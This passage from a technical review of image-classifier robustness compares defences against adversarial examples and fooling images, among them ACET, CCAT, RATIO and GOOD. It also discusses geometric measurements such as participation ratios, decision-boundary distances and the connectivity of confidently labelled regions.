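Training with CEDA reproduced Goodfellow and colleagues' result on a larger scale. It reduced the model's confidence on noise to the lowest possible value, 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred, but on every dataset except MNIST, a search near the noise found inputs that the model classified with near-certainty. ACET kept confidence low even after the search. Neither method changed test error much.

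ACET also made the networks less confident on adversarial examples, although its training included no adversarially altered photographs or digits. CEDA had almost no such effect. Lower confidence doesn't make the labels correct, and many may still have been wrong, but it does make some attacks detectable. At a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, every adversarial example made on the ordinary network passes, but only 59.0% of those made on the ACET network do. With ACET on CIFAR-100, 97.5% still pass.

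With ACET, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 76.4%. So ACET did not make the network cautious about everything outside its training classes, yet it did lower confidence on attacked photographs of those classes. Like the training noise, the attacked photographs had been altered slightly by a search for changes that raise confidence.

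### Teaching uncertainty near the data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, took the opposite route. They used no noise images, and changed both the attack and the labels in adversarial training. Instead of keeping the full label on every attacked image, their method (CCAT) makes the target less certain as the perturbation δ grows:

target = λ(δ) · (original label) + (1 − λ(δ)) / K

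λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the target probability of the right class is 100% for an unchanged image, 41% at a tenth of the perturbation budget and 10.1% at half of it. The target is almost uniform across the classes near the edge of the budget, which is meant to make the network extend this uncertainty to images farther away. Half of each batch consists of unchanged images with full labels. The attack used in training maximizes the confidence in any wrong class, because the network is meant to reject images it classifies with low confidence.

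Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. They then attacked test images and counted wrong labels among the attacked images that could pass. They also made "distal adversarial examples" by starting from uniform noise and searching for the highest confidence while changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on MNIST or 0.03 on the other datasets. The table shows the error under attack at the training budget and the share of distal examples that passed. Adversarial training here uses the same half-and-half mixture as CCAT.

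| Training | Error under attack: MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Optimized noise accepted: MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial | 1.7% | 56.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| CCAT | 7.4% | 39.1% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On MNIST, adversarial training removed nearly all the errors on attacked digits but had no effect on the optimized noise. CCAT dealt with the noise on all three datasets while protecting against attacks about as well as adversarial training. Both methods train on images from the same small neighbourhoods of the data, so the difference must come from what the network learns to do there. Networks that learn to stay confident throughout the neighbourhood tend to be confident about noise too, unlike networks that learn to become less confident with distance.

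CCAT protects by rejecting inputs, so its protection is not the same as robust accuracy. It is also limited near photographs. When the attack had twice the budget used in training, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 was 92.4%, about the same as the 93.7% for adversarial training. Evidently, a search that starts from a photograph can still find a confident wrong label even when a search that starts from noise cannot.

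Some of CCAT's success may be due to weak attacks. Where confidence is flat, the input gradient is close to zero, so a search has no direction to follow. On SVHN, the most effective attack run found errors on 23.6% of images for CCAT, while all 84 runs together found errors on 39.1%. For adversarial training, the same figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. If more runs keep finding more errors near the data, they might also find some images near noise that the model classifies with high confidence.

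Stutz and colleagues also tested a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged and scores each image by its Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far its hidden-layer values lie from those of the training classes. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted only 2.4% of the optimized noise, but the error under attack was 94.1%. This clearly separates the two failures, though the noise was optimized to raise the classifier's confidence, not the detector's score. Optimizing for the detector's score might have got more noise accepted.

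### Searching near the data and away from it

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, joined adversarial training and ACET in one objective, called RATIO:

E_data[ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₁} L(x + δ, y) ] + λ · E_out[ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂} L(z + δ, uniform) ]

RATIO's first term is adversarial training on labelled images x. The second searches around outliers z, images from outside the classes, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly there. RATIO reduces to adversarial training without the second term, and to ACET without the search in the first. Without either search, it is outlier exposure, which only penalizes confidence on unchanged outliers. Augustin and colleagues trained all these variants, so their experiment nearly tests each ingredient separately.

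The outliers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. For Restricted ImageNet, they were photographs from the ImageNet classes it leaves out. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under AutoAttack, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet. The last two columns measure how well confidence separates test images from new outliers, some noise and some photographs, after a search has changed each outlier by up to 1.0 in the L2 norm. The score is the probability that a random test image gets higher confidence than a random optimized outlier, so 50% is no better than guessing.

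| Training | Robust accuracy: CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet | Separation from optimized outliers: CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 18.2% |
| ACET | 52.3% | 28.8% | 6.2% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Adversarial | 70.4% | 68.1% | 47.7% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| RATIO | 73.3% | 68.4% | 49.2% | 83.6% | 97.5% |

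Training on outliers without a search did not improve robust accuracy, so Abbasi and Gagné's result probably depended on their weak attack. With the search, the network correctly classified more than half of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, even though training never attacked a labelled image. Augustin and colleagues explain that the search stops irrelevant features from changing the network's confidence around outliers, which also reduces the influence of those features around real images.

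The carry-over was much weaker on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This makes sense for SVHN, because photographs of everyday things look so little like house numbers that a network can separate them without learning much about small changes to digits. The CIFAR-10 outliers are closer to the data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the collection they were drawn from still contains objects from CIFAR-10 classes even after the CIFAR images are removed. Part of ACET's training on CIFAR-10 was therefore almost adversarial training near the data, but with a different label. Restricted ImageNet fits this explanation less well, since its outliers are also ordinary photographs. Augustin and colleagues searched around those outliers for only ten steps, compared with 20 to 40 on CIFAR-10, which may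 have been too weak for such large images.

Adversarial training also helped against fooling images. With blurred noise as the outliers, it raised the separation score on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% under ordinary training to 67.9%. Halving the training budget to 0.25 reduced the score to 38.8%, so more protection near the data went with more protection around this noise. Plain uniform noise did not follow this pattern, scoring 67.8% with the smaller budget and 62.0% with the larger one. Another adversarially trained network with a budget of 0.5 scored only 20.7% on uniform noise. Even without a search, it gave much of this noise higher confidence than it gave photographs. Augustin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to training their own networks on more heavily altered copies of the images.

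Adversarial training looks better by these scores than in Stutz and colleagues' test, where 75.0% of optimized noise passed. Their threshold must be low enough to admit nearly all correctly classified photographs, including those on which a robust network has little confidence, so noise passes it easily. A network can therefore rank most photographs above most optimized noise and still fail at a useful threshold. Their search also allowed larger changes, since changing every CIFAR-10 value by 0.03 gives an L2 norm of 1.66.

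RATIO did a little better than adversarial training on robust accuracy and a little better than ACET on outliers. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller budget, adding the outlier term raised robust accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%. But this is weak evidence for a common cause, because RATIO also uses many more training images. Adversarial training tends to overfit its training set, and Augustin and colleagues suggest that the larger effective training set accounts for some of the gain. ACET training was unstable on CIFAR-10, so they used a smaller network for it than for the other methods, which weakens that comparison. On CIFAR-100 they could not get ACET to work at all.

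JEM-0, a classifier also trained to model which images are plausible, had a different mix of results. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.5%, but its separation score after a search was only 16.5% on blurred noise and 2.5% on uniform noise. Its designers had written that it does not confidently classify nonsensical images, but Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. Learning about plausible images helped it more with small perturbations than with fooling images, which a model of plausibility should fix.

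*HALO* (2025) repeats the comparison on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs. Training against attacks on only the data or only the outliers protected just the kind used in training, while training against both protected both. Augustin and colleagues, by contrast, found that protection carried over on CIFAR-10. The difference may be because two-dimensional inputs let a network fit the two regions separately. Photographs and outliers with 3,072 values share thousands of directions in which neither varies much, and a network that becomes less sensitive to such a direction around one kind of image may well become less sensitive to it around the other.

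### Guarantees around outliers

All the low confidences so far depend on a search having failed to find anything higher. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the search with a proof, in a method called GOOD. It uses interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and works out a range for every unit, one layer at a time. To get a unit's upper limit, it multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of the layer below and negative weights by the lower limits. At the last layer this gives an upper limit D_kl on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l, and so a limit on confidence:

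confidence ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl), with D_kk = 0

For example, if no logit can exceed any of the nine others by more than 1, confidence cannot go above 23.2% anywhere within the perturbation budget. GOOD trains the network to make these limits small around outliers while also minimizing the usual loss on labelled images.

On SVHN, with a budget of 0.03 per pixel value, a version of GOOD guarantees a separation score of at least 97.3% for each of four kinds of outlier. On CIFAR-10, however, applying the guarantee to every outlier also lowered confidence on real test images, because the outlier collection contains objects from CIFAR-10's classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied it only to the easiest 80% of outliers. The guaranteed score at a budget of 0.01 was then 95.3% for uniform noise but only 42.3% for CIFAR-100 photographs.

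The proofs matter because a search can miss a high-confidence input even when one exists. Around most of the MNIST outliers, the gradient of the GOOD networks' output was exactly zero, which gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues had to start some searches from images that had worked on other networks, and without these CEDA in particular looked much more robust than it was. This casts some doubt on CEDA's 10.2% for optimized noise on MNIST. GOOD's guarantees, which don't depend on a search, show that a network can have low confidence throughout the neighbourhood of noise.

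The network with this guarantee classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of the same design. Bitterwolf and colleagues contrast this with the 71.2% accuracy of networks that interval bound propagation certifies around the test images, at a similar perturbation budget. Around outliers, one flat output satisfies the requirement everywhere, whereas near the data the output has to stay constant around each photograph and still differ between a cat and a dog. So the failure around outliers can be removed with much less loss of accuracy than the failure near the data, even if the same steep responses contribute to both.

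### Two causes, or one cause treated in one place?

The table summarizes the interventions. The result before an arrow is for ordinary training, and the result after it is for the method. Cells are blank where there is no comparable figure. Figures are for CIFAR-10 unless the row names another dataset. "Separation" is the score for blurred noise after a search, except for GOOD, where it is the guaranteed score for uniform noise.

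| Method and study | Adversarial examples | Fooling images |
|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise, Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST | | Errors on noise 98.35% → 0%; one step from noise still fools the network |
| Random noise added to digits, Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST | FGSM errors 89.4% → 86.2% or 90.4% | |
| Fooling-image class, Nguyen and colleagues | | MNIST: no benefit; ImageNet: median confidence 88.1% → 11.7% |
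| Dustbin class, Abbasi and Gagné | Success of two-step attack 89.2% → 49.3% | |
| CEDA, Hein and colleagues | Confidence 100% → 100% | Confidence on optimized noise 100% → 98.5% |
| ACET with noise, Hein and colleagues | Confidence 100% → 63.3% | Confidence on optimized noise 100% → 11.2% |
| Outlier exposure, Augustin and colleagues | Robust accuracy 0% → 0% | Separation 0% → 0% |
| ACET with photographs, Augustin and colleagues | Robust accuracy 0% → 52.3% | Separation 0% → 84.5% |
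| Adversarial training, Augustin and colleagues | Robust accuracy 0% → 70.4% | Separation 0% → 67.9% |
| JEM-0, Augustin and colleagues | Robust accuracy 0% → 40.5% | Separation 0% → 16.5% |
| RATIO, Augustin and colleagues | Robust accuracy 0% → 73.3% | Separation 0% → 88.9% |
| CCAT, Stutz and colleagues | Error with rejection 100% → 68.4% | Optimized noise accepted 83.3% → 0% |
| GOOD, Bitterwolf and colleagues | | Guaranteed separation 0% → 95.3% |

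Outlier exposure and CEDA had no effect on adversarial examples, but this is not evidence against a shared cause, because neither method had cured fooling images. A small search around noise could still fool networks trained with either one. The same may be true of the extra class that Nguyen and colleagues added on ImageNet, since a network can learn to detect a generator's style without changing how steeply it responds to other inputs.

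The most useful comparisons are between methods that differ only in whether they search around outliers. Hein and colleagues used the same noise for CEDA and ACET, and only ACET, which searches, lowered confidence on adversarial examples. Augustin and colleagues used the same photographs for outlier exposure and ACET, and only ACET gave any robust accuracy. If the two failures had entirely separate causes, this search should not have helped with attacks on real images. The most likely shared factor is sensitivity to small, well-chosen changes. Training with the search penalizes this sensitivity, unlike plain training on outliers. The benefit carried over less on SVHN, where the outliers look least like the data, which suggests that training reduced the sensitivity mainly in the region it searched.

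However, treating one cause in one region cannot explain CCAT's results. Like adversarial training, CCAT trains near the data, and it protects against attacks there about equally well. Yet on CIFAR-10, 0% of optimized noise passes the threshold with CCAT, compared with 75.0% with adversarial training. So fooling images also depend on whether the network has learned to lose confidence as an image moves away from the data, which matters much less for adversarial examples. A network that hasn't learned this can be highly confident about noise even if small changes to any image barely affect its output.

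CCAT changes both the attack used in training and the labels, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Keeping the attack the same and varying only the labels would show how much of the difference is due to the labels. To test for the shared factor, researchers could train ACET networks on outliers at several distances from the data and measure the input gradient around both photographs and noise. If the gradient around photographs shrank as robust accuracy rose, that would be much more direct evidence that one change in the network had reduced both failures.

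## Does one geometric measurement predict both failures?

Researchers have looked for one measurement that predicts both failures. The most ambitious candidate is the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. A simpler case shows how one region's geometry could produce two kinds of error.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Networks mislabel some photographs when strong random noise covers them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected these mistakes with adversarial examples. Around any photograph there is a set of inputs that the network mislabels. Random noise shows how much of the neighbourhood this set takes up, while an attack looks for the point in the set that is nearest to the photograph. If the set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary,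 the error rate in noise fixes the distance to the nearest error:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the error rate, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels the image has.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an image with 150,528 values. At the larger size, a network that classifies 99% of noisy images correctly still has an error about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

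To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues measured how much noise made a network misclassify each test image 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the predicted line. Adversarial training and training on noisy photographs both increased the noise a network could tolerate and the distance from an image to the nearest error. The formula fit the adversarially trained network least well, because that network's errors were farther away than predicted.

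Predictions for a single image can be less accurate. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of noise samples with σ = 0.08 got the label "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

For images with Gaussian noise already added, a theorem shows that the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate on the noisy images. The limit holds for error sets of any shape, and a half-space reaches it exactly. So if a model makes errors on noisy images, at least half of those images have an error within this distance. For clean photographs, the formula works only if the boundary is nearly flat. It failed for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which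 resisted small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

Noisy photographs aren't fooling images, since people can still recognize them. But the same reasoning might extend to unrecognizable inputs.

### The region a network labels confidently

Salvatore and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning to the whole space of images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all valid images that get at least a chosen probability for that class, which is 90% for CIFAR-10:

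PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) ≥ 0.9 }

They argue that this region extends in almost every direction of image space. A fooling image would then be a typical point in the region, and an adversarial example would be a point in it close to a photograph from another class.

To sample the region, they start from uniform noise and follow the gradient of the log-probability of class c, clipping pixel values to the valid range after each step. The search stops as soon as the probability reaches the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times and compute the participation ratio of the resulting images:

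PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances of the sample along its principal directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the ratio as a soft count of the directions in which the data vary. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 100. If one of those 100 has 99 times the variance of each of the other 99, the ratio is about 4.

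Salvatore and colleagues also estimated dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. That method needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, so for these regions it gives only lower bounds. The table shows participation ratios.

| Network and target | Pixel values | Photographs | Confidently labelled region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
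| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| CLIP, a string of gibberish | 150,528 | none exist | over 135,000 |

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, although nobody had trained them to reduce this ratio. The distance from the starting noise to the end of the search grew as the ratio fell. The average squared distance was close to zero for the regions with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. Searches from photographs ended slightly closer to their starting points than searches from noise did, but the two distances were correlated across networks. Both trends also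 appeared in robust ImageNet networks, at a threshold of 80%.

The samples also show how recent robust networks respond to a search from noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people can recognize the horses, dogs and deer, whose regions have ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a second network, with 60.04% robust accuracy, they can recognize the dogs and horses, whose ratios are 307 and 289. In a third, with 43.21%, the ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples look like anything. Almost all the other samples, even from the most robust networks, look like noise.

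A region with a lower ratio hasn't necessarily shrunk towards the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each region with those of natural images. The overlap was no greater than chance in standard networks and only slightly greater in the most robust ones. Samples from robust networks did, however, have more of their variation in broad patches and less in fine grain, as photographs do.

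### What the participation ratio measures here

Strictly speaking, each of these regions has the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so an image with a probability just above 90% stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. This is true however robust the network is. The images that people would call cats also form a region with full dimension, since a cat image with a trace of noise still looks like a cat. A ratio of 250 or 3,060 therefore describes how a particular sample of the region spreads out, which depends on how the search produced the sample.

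The search starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If the search barely moves the noise, the ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the region looks like. It will be slightly lower because the usual estimate is biased downward when samples are limited. Chun and colleagues show how to correct this bias. For N noise samples with D values each, the estimate is about D / (1 + D/N). A million samples of plain noise at CIFAR-10 size would give 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. At ImageNet size, they would give about 131,000, close to the figures for ResNet-50 and CLIP.

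The high ratios are therefore mostly a property of the starting noise. If the search began with plain coloured rectangles, which vary in only three dimensions, and barely changed them, the same network would get a ratio of about 3. The experiment does show that a short search from almost any noise image reaches high confidence in any class. That is an important finding about fooling images, and it holds whether or not the region is 3,060-dimensional.

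The figure for photographs also depends on the choice of sample, because photographs of cats are only some of the images that people can recognize as cats. Suppose each ImageNet-sized picture contains a cat photograph at half the width and height, surrounded by random static. People would still easily recognize the cat. If pixel values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the photographs alone have a ratio of 20, these pictures have a ratio of about 500. A fair comparison would sample human and machine categories in the same way.

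Distance and dimension are also linked by arithmetic. Suppose a search moves CIFAR-10-sized noise by an average squared distance of 3, and the movements vary equally along the same 20 directions and do not depend on the starting noise. The ratio is then about 3,010. If the average squared distance is 100, the ratio falls to 236, whatever shape the region has outside the sampled points. The link is not perfect, because moving every image by the same amount in the same direction would leave the ratio at 3,072. Still, the fall in dimension and the rise in distance come from the same searches, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

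The results for frogs fit this reading. Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled almost half of its noise samples as frogs, and frogs have the highest ratio in the network with 43.21% robust accuracy. If the second network already gives plain noise a fairly high frog score, the search needs to make only small changes.

### Does a region have to fill space to be close to everything?

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. The region is a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions and has no width in the others, with its centre at a random point in the space of images. From another random point, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is about

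(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term is exact, since two random values between 0 and 1 differ by an average squared amount of 1/6. The second is the distance left to cover within the ellipsoid's own d dimensions, treating it as a sphere of radius R.

The result depends heavily on R. If the ellipsoid varies as much as uniform noise in each of its d dimensions, R is √(d/12). The expected squared distance is then about 510 for d = 10, 474 for d = 250 and 44 for d = 3,072. The distance falls as the dimension rises, as the argument requires. But changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so such a change would usually not reach even a full-dimensional ellipsoid of this size. The model gives the direction of the trend but does not explain why such small changes succeed.

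Treating the ellipsoid as a sphere can also make the distance much too small. If 1,536 of the 3,072 half-widths are 32 and the rest are zero, the formula gives a distance of zero. The true squared distance is at least 256, because the ellipsoid has no width in half of the directions. This error matters for robust networks, whose samples vary much more in some directions than in others.

Ford and colleagues' half-space gives a more realistic distance with a far smaller region. Suppose a linear classifier spreads its weights over all 3,072 values and confidently assigns only one in a million uniform noise images to a class. Each noise value has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the formula puts the region about 1.4 from a typical noise image. The squared distance is about 1.9, within what a budget of 8/255 allows, so nearly all noise images are close to the region even though almost none are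 in it.

This separates two claims that Salvatore and colleagues combine. A network can have confident regions close to every image without those regions taking up much volume. This happens in the half-space because the score keeps rising in one direction as many small pixel changes add up. Whether a small change is enough depends on how steeply the score rises, which dimension alone does not determine.

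Robust networks raise a further difficulty. For the regions with the lowest ratios, the search from noise moves a squared distance of about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images. Yet the most robust networks still have adversarial examples within a squared distance of 3 for more than a quarter of test photographs. Part of the gap arises because the search doesn't look for the nearest point in the region, so it gives only an upper limit on the distance. The search also has a harder target, 90% confidence in one particular class.

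### How much can the 18 networks show?

Nearly all of the 18 networks had some form of adversarial training, which produces gentler slopes. Gentler slopes alone would raise robust accuracy and make a search that starts from noise travel farther, so they could explain the whole correlation even if the dimension affected neither.

The fixed 90% threshold adds to the problem because it is harder for robust networks to reach than for standard ones. For a robust network, the region even leaves out many photographs it classifies correctly. Setting each network's threshold at its median confidence on correctly classified photographs would show how much of the trend remains.

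The search also varied. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes added noise or momentum to reach the threshold on more robust networks, and they never completed the search for two combinations of network and class. They left out networks whose gradients do little to guide a search, which makes sense but may exclude some networks that would test the idea best. CCAT, for example, kept confidence low around noise but left many photographs open to attack. If the ratio for such a network were low, dimension would predict its behaviour on noise better than it would predict its robust accuracy.

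An earlier study found the opposite trend with another measure of dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, which shares two authors with the 2026 study, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for an image that the network would assign to a target class. They searched only within a random flat subspace through a photograph of a different class. If a search in d dimensions is just enough to reach a probability of 50%, the target class's region has an effective dimension of about D − d. This follows from how flat spaces intersect. For example, in three dimensions, a random line usually hits a plane but misses another line.

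By this measure, every class region of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had more than 3,000 dimensions. The agreement with the later figure is useful because these searches started from photographs rather than noise. But networks with higher-dimensional regions made fewer errors on noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. Networks with more training images or wider layers also had higher-dimensional regions. Averaging several networks, however, improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

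Robustness to random corruption differs from robustness to attacks, so the two trends do not strictly contradict each other. But they conflict with the simple rule that lower dimension means a better network, especially because Ford and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness tend to improve together.

A linear classifier suggests why the measures can disagree. Almost any straight line through an image reaches high confidence in a class if the search can go far enough. The subspace method sets no limit on distance, so it would give the region 3,071 dimensions whether the score's slope is steep or gentle. A search from noise has to travel farther when the slope is gentler, so it is much more sensitive to the slope, and a gentle slope is what protects against small changes. Running both methods on the same 18 networks would show whether robustness is associated with the region's dimension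 or mainly with the distance a search has to cover.

Comparing classes within one network would be another good test, because it holds training and architecture fixed. In the network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratio for frogs is more than twice the ratio for dogs. If the region's dimension governs adversarial examples, an attack should need smaller changes to turn a truck into a frog than into a dog.

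### The boundary around photographs

Measurements that start from photographs avoid the problem with noise. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change that would flip each label. Next they looked for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then one perpendicular to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then measured the distance to the boundary along random directions within the space these changes span.

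The distance grew smoothly but more and more slowly as they added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between the directions they had found. Adversarial training moved the boundary away and made it flatter. The training method affected both properties much more than the architecture or the accuracy on clean images did.

If each of the nine wrong classes had one flat boundary, and pixel values had no limits, an exact search of this kind would find no more directions after nine. The boundaries in these networks must therefore curve around the photographs. The half-space describes the nearest error well but the region around it incompletely. These results support the claim that wrong labels surround a photograph in many directions, but they cover only 50 of the 3,072 dimensions and concern changes of label, not confident regions.

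### One connected region?

If both failures come from one region, a path should lead from an adversarial example to a fooling image with the same label without the network's confidence dropping. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such paths in GoogLeNet. They blended two images with the same label, found the blend with the highest loss and adjusted it to lower the loss, moving only at right angles to the line between the two images. They then joined the adjusted image to each of the original two and repeated the procedure wherever the loss still exceeded 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9% for the class.

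They found such paths between photographs, and between a photograph of a golf ball and a photograph of a revolver that they had altered until the network labelled it a golf ball. They also joined two images made from noise, one that looked a little like a golf ball and one that contained only fine patterns. They found a path for every pair they tried.

The straight lines between images were less uniform. In 5,000 pairs of photographs, the highest loss along the line averaged 2.27, or a probability of about 10%. When one image in the pair was an adversarial example, the average was 5.82, or a probability of about 0.3%. Adversarial examples are therefore connected to photographs of their new class, but less directly than those photographs are to one another.

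The paths are weaker evidence of a shared cause than they might seem. Adjusting a blend to restore its label is itself a search for a small change that raises confidence. For two photographs, the largest change in any pixel was 1% to 5% of the image's maximum pixel value. If small changes easily fool a network, such paths will be easy to find.

Vrabel and colleagues also found paths in an untrained network, and they suspect that high dimension alone produces them. They divide the space of images into small cubes and treat each cube's label as random. A cube in 3,072 dimensions shares a face with 6,144 others, so even a cube with a rare label will usually have neighbours with the same label, and chains of these cubes can cross the whole space. They offer this explanation as a conjecture. Real networks give similar labels to nearby images, so the labels aren't independent.

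*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends the search from paths to loops. Every sampled loop of images with the same label could be filled by a surface of images that also had that label, up to the resolution of the test, so the paper found no sign of holes in the regions. But a region can be connected and free of holes whether its boundary is close to photographs or far from them, so neither property predicts how small a change will flip a label.
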